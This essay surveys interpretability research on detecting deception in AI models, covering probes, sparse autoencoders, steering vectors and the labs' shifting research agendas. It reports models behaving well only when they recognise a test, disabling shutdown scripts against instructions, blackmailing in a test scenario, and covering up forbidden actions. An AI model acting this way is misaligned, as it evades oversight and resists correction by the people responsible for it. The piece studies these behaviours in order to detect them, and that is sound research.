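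But the pragmatist has to measure whether a probe works, which is unusually hard for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that a test needs examples that people can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and that researchers don't yet have them. A model that says something false may be confused or playing a part. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog notes that earlier detectors did not generalise from one type of lie to another. It also notes that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

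### What would make the search a guarantee

The hope of making a model safe by listing all its features and checking the list goes by the name "enumerative safety". In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël objects that the procedure is very poorly specified. For the deception search, one can specify it like this:

1. If the model is going to deceive people, it must explicitly represent something that shows this.
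2. It represents this as a direction in the activations that the team searched.
3. The dictionary has an entry for every such direction.
4. Anyone who read that entry's label would recognise it as a sign of deception.
5. No label suggests deception.
6. So the model isn't going to deceive people.

The team could strengthen most of this argument by searching more layers, training larger dictionaries and checking the labels more carefully. These improvements would not help if the model misled people without representing anything about misleading them, just as a chess program can bring its queen out early without representing a preference for doing so. For example, a model rewarded for high customer ratings might learn many small habits of wording that together leave out bad news. A perfect catalogue of its features might include one for each habit and none for deception.

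The search is therefore a guarantee only on the premise that a model can't deceive without explicitly representing deception. This premise is stronger than the claim that a network explicitly represents whatever it computes with, because deception might not be one of those things. Counting something as deception only if the model explicitly intends it would make the premise true by definition. But the guarantee would then not cover models that mislead people in other ways, which may be just as harmful.

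*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* describes the gap between intentional descriptions, such as "deception", which treat a system as having aims and beliefs, and the algorithmic descriptions that interpretability researchers give. Nobody has worked out how the two kinds of description are related, and a team needs at least a partial answer before it can decide what to look for in a network.

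Even if every premise were true, the search would set an impractical standard, because almost any capable language model will represent deception as a topic and so would fail. A more useful guarantee would be that all the features involved in the model's own deception stay inactive while it works. To show this, the team would still need the full catalogue, and would also have to tell those features apart from the ones that represent liars in stories.

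Companies haven't relied on catalogues for their safety arguments so far. Anthropic used no interpretability methods in its October 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, according to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*. It did use autoencoder features in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, but as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

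### Google DeepMind changes course

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to completely reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed by progress towards that goal, including its own. Autoencoders still left a substantial reconstruction error. Larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error wasn't just noise from overlapping features. Networks also often compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes causal experiments hard to interpret. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things worth investigating for their own sake, such as recognising that they were being tested.

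The team now starts from a "North Star", its term for a goal that would help make advanced AI safe. Since the goal usually concerns future models, researchers choose a proxy task that they can measure on present models and that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop a new method only when these fail, an approach the team calls "method minimalism".

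Its leading example is work at Anthropic on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Researchers made a steering vector for awareness of being tested from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. Autoencoders, which researchers had hoped would find cleaner directions for concepts, did no better than this simple vector.

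A realist might ask whether the vector stood for awareness of being tested. It could also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind raises this possibility in a footnote, doubts that it happened here, and says researchers need to check for it. The question matters to a pragmatist too, since the 8 per cent figure is useful only if the model would behave that way when it believed nobody was testing it.

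In another example, the team studied a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when it learned that the computer would shut it down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, it always complied. Someone could have spent months looking for a "self-preservation feature" when clarifying the prompt was enough to answer the question. This explanation may not cover other models, because researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

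Under this approach, the team that found no deception entry would ask why it was looking for one. If the company wants to monitor conversations, the team should compare the dictionary with a probe and with a second model that reads the transcripts. If it wants to know whether a particular suspicious answer was deceptive, the team could change the prompt and see how the model responds. Google DeepMind also thinks it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until researchers have better examples of naturally arising deception.

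Some people who value basic science objected to the essay. One commenter argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans that might prove useful within ten years. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. It claims that too many already do, so the next researcher to choose a project should lean towards practical tasks.

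### Sparse autoencoders put to work

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to reduce their reconstruction error for a given level of sparsity. The team later thought it had learned little from this, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder's dictionary to be useful. It learned more by testing predictions about tasks. For instance, it expected a probe using a few dictionary entries to generalize better to unfamiliar texts than a probe on the raw activations, but the dictionary probe generally did no better.

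*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews two large comparisons from the same year. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and another on the entries of an autoencoder for the same model. The autoencoder didn't improve the predictions, including when there were few examples, when one answer was much rarer than the other, and when some labels were wrong.

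In the second comparison, Wu and colleagues generated texts for 500 concepts and tested ways of detecting the concepts with Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods, including a linear classifier and asking a language model, outperformed the autoencoder. The researchers also tried to make the model include a chosen concept in its answers. Raising the autoencoder entry that best predicted the concept worked less well than asking for the concept in the prompt or training the model further on examples.

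An autoencoder can't add information to the activations, but it could put the information already there into a more convenient form. This should help most when examples are scarce or labels are unreliable, so the poor results in those conditions are the most damaging. Google DeepMind cites an exception, a study in which autoencoders did better at detecting personal information, though not when the data were only in English.

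The results weaken one argument for realism. If dictionary entries were the network's own variables, a classifier that used them should keep working on new kinds of text, because it would rely on the distinctions the network makes. The classifiers' failure to do so suggests that these dictionaries didn't contain the right variables for these tasks, though the network may still have variables of its own.

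Peng, Movva and colleagues draw a different lesson. Autoencoders did badly only on tasks where the researcher had named the concept beforehand, and they did well when the researcher didn't know which concepts to look for. One such task is to find out what successful news headlines have in common, given thousands of headlines and the number of readers each attracted. An autoencoder can supply a long list of candidate concepts, from economic inequality to cats, and the researcher can test which of them predict readership. Another task is to find out what a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem. A probe can't help with either task until someone proposes a concept to probe for.

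By this standard, the team that searched its dictionary for "deception" misused it, since the team already had a concept in mind and could have trained a probe. It could have made better use of the dictionary by collecting conversations in which the model behaved strangely, finding which entries were unusually active in them, and reading those entries' labels without deciding in advance what to look for. Google DeepMind credits dictionary methods with several discoveries of this kind, including a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, and features that track whether a model can recall facts about a person or place. The dictionary doesn't have to be complete or unique for this purpose, since researchers can test the resulting hypotheses with other experiments.

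### When success on a proxy misleads

Joshi and colleagues think the autoencoder probes that failed on unfamiliar texts show the risk of relying on proxy tasks. Success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out other explanations that predict success on the proxy but failure on the goal. In their view, the probes' failure was to be expected because the training texts hadn't determined which features should carry over.

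Suppose, for example, that a model's activation has two coordinates, one for deception and one for role-play, and that in the training data the model role-plays in every deceptive answer and in no honest one. Honest answers then have the activation (0, 0) and deceptive ones (1, 1), so a probe that reads only the first coordinate and a probe that reads only the second both score 100 per cent. When the model deceives a customer without role-playing, the activation is (1, 0), and only the first probe detects the deception. The second probe also raises a false alarm whenever the model plays an honest character, because the activation is then (0, 1). More data of the original kind, however much, would not distinguish the two probes.

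A similar case arose in the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where many steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, but not all of them changed how often it resorted to blackmail in one of the test scenarios. Measuring only whether the model mentioned the test would have missed this difference. Jack Lindsey, who led the work, is wary of choosing a measurable task too early. He prefers to explore first and use such tasks as a final check.

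Pragmatists can answer that they already look for such failures. Google DeepMind warns that a detector might learn to catch only models that write "I should lie now", and tells researchers to keep asking how a proxy could diverge from the real goal. Pragmatists would test both probes on honest role-play and on deception without role-play, then keep the one that still worked. A realist would collect the same texts to find out which coordinate represented deception.

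The two sides differ more about what to do when nobody has thought of role-play. Researchers can use a theory of identifiability to work out which kind of variation their data must contain before anything fails. That is an advantage, but they still have to think of the concepts that might vary and notice that role-play and deception always occur together. Both sides also face a harder problem when the goal concerns future models. No present test contains the relevant cases, and an identifiability theorem about the activations of current models doesn't extend to those of future models without further assumptions.

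### Defences of full understanding

A few days after the DeepMind essay, Leo Gao of OpenAI published a defence of the older goal, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the conclusions researchers draw may be wrong. With a debugger, a programmer can inspect the whole running program and often sees at once that several assumptions were mistaken. Gao thinks being able to inspect a model in this way would help most with questions that researchers can't settle from behaviour alone, such as whether a model is secretly working against its developers.

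Gao also argues that developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of foreseeing when it will stop working. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until the fault disappears has no such warning. A commenter added that practical detection methods may become less effective with use, because a model trained to avoid setting off a detector may learn to hide what the detector looks for.

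Gao also argues that progress in ambitious research can be measured. One demanding test replaces a network's activations with values predicted from the written explanations of its features, and checks whether the network still works as well as before. If it does, little of importance can be missing from the catalogue, which bears directly on the search for deception. But according to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so the field has to use weaker ones for now.

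The progress Gao reports comes from training new networks that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao's team forces most of a network's weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. In a sparse network, the team can explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team tests the explanation by replacing everything else in the network with average values.

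Sparser weights make a network less capable for its size. In a summary of the work, Gao calls such networks extremely expensive to train and run, and thinks it unlikely that anyone will build leading models this way. Gao also admits that parts picked at random from these networks are much harder to understand than the parts in the chosen circuits. Gao hopes to build a fully understandable model at the level of GPT-1, a 2018 predecessor of today's chatbots, and to learn from it how to understand larger models.

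A commenter replying to Gao argued that anyone who wants to answer a question about a network with certainty would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in it could overturn the answer. That would require taking in all the network's detail, which is more than a person can manage. If ambitious researchers settle for well-supported answers instead, the commenter saw little reason to call their work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

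In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published a bolder defence, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too soon. Many neurons in early image models seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and superposition seemed to explain why, so much of the field turned to autoencoders. Cammarata blames the design of those models and the weakness of the tools. Almost no neurons made sense in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

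If this is right, it would help the realist in two ways. First, the network's own operations single out the axes that neurons lie on, so the analyst's method did not invent them. Second, the team can count the neurons, so it could read the label of every one and know that it had skipped none, whereas nobody knows how many entries a dictionary is missing.

It could still miss deception. A variable spread thinly over thousands of neurons might not appear in any of their labels, and a neuron that is easy to interpret from the texts that activate it most may do something else at lower activations. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and its clearest result concerns image models.

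### The laboratories in late 2026

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a shift similar to Google DeepMind's. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes at other levels of detail how models think.

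Some of the reasons are new. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other models also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". The decline in written reasoning complicates the advice to try simple methods first. Reading Gemini's written reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown, but this method will explain less as models write down less, which gives pragmatists a practical reason to look inside them.

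Interpretability researchers can also study activations without looking for feature directions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced an autoencoder whose middle layer is English text. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed their main findings with other methods. AI agents with the tool were also better than agents without it at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

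This success supports pragmatism more than realism about directions, since the method doesn't require the model to represent anything as a direction. The training also doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so the independent checks matter. A description that doesn't mention deception is no better evidence that the model is honest than a feature dictionary with no entry for deception.

None of the three companies has settled on a single approach. Anthropic was still developing sparse autoencoders in June 2026 and described them as a valuable tool. Google DeepMind's team released a new set of autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models three weeks after explaining why it had made them a lower priority. The team's 2026 updates dealt with practical questions. Rajamanoharan and others reported that Gemini sometimes takes undesired actions even when it can tell that it is being evaluated, and Engels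 and others wrote about filtering fine-tuning examples.

OpenAI has remained closest to the ambitious goal, which it has called "a very ambitious bet", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools*. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had been discussing buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

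### How much has to be settled

A middle course is to ask how much the evidence has to determine for a particular task, rather than demanding the network's one true set of features or accepting whatever works. The table gives the equivalence class that Joshi and colleagues suggest for each of three tasks.

| Task | Equivalence class | What may remain undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Affine | Any stretching, rotation, mixing or shift of the whole space that one can reverse |
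| Steering | Blockwise | Mixing within the subspace for one concept, but not between concepts |
| Editing a piece of knowledge | Elementwise | Only the order and scale of single features |

Suppose a model's activations record a deception value d and a topic value t. One analyst describes the activations with d and t, and another with d + t and d − t. The second description is just as good for classification. The first analyst flags answers with d above 0.5, and the second flags exactly the same answers by checking whether the two numbers add up to more than 1, since (d + t) + (d − t) = 2d.

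The second description can mislead researchers who use it for steering. If a researcher treats its first number as deception and lowers it by 1 while holding the second fixed, d and t each fall by a half, so the topic of the model's output changes too. Steering requires a description that separates deception from topic.

A description used to remove deception need not separate its different parts. Let f stand for false statements, o for withholding information and t for the topic, and suppose a description gives f + o, f − o and t. Setting the first two numbers to zero removes both kinds of deception and leaves the topic alone. But a company may want its model to stop making false statements while still withholding people's home addresses. Lowering f + o by 1, with the other entries fixed, would lower f and o by 0.5 each. To change f alone by adjusting a single entry, the company needs a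 description with a separate entry for f. That entry could equal 2f, because only the scale differs.

How much of this dispute a team needs to settle depends on its goal. A team can build a monitor without deciding whether the deception direction is real, but editing one behaviour without changing related ones requires something closer to what the realist asks for, at least for the features involved.

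The three classes are only proposals, and Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question which ones are enough in practice. Braun's steering vectors pointed in distinct directions and worked about equally well, so rough steering may need less than the table suggests. A classifier may need more, because the affine class ensures that a good boundary exists in every acceptable description, but not that training will find it. The error in the probe that mistook role-play for deception would go unnoticed if the test data had the same flaw as the training data.

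The table also has no row for the team's original search. All three classes concern how well the evidence determines the features in a description, but even an elementwise description, the strictest class, could leave a feature out. Showing that a model has no deception feature requires a description that is complete as well as determinate. According to Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theory, dictionaries recover the most common features first, so a feature active in one conversation in a million is among those a dictionary is most likely to miss.
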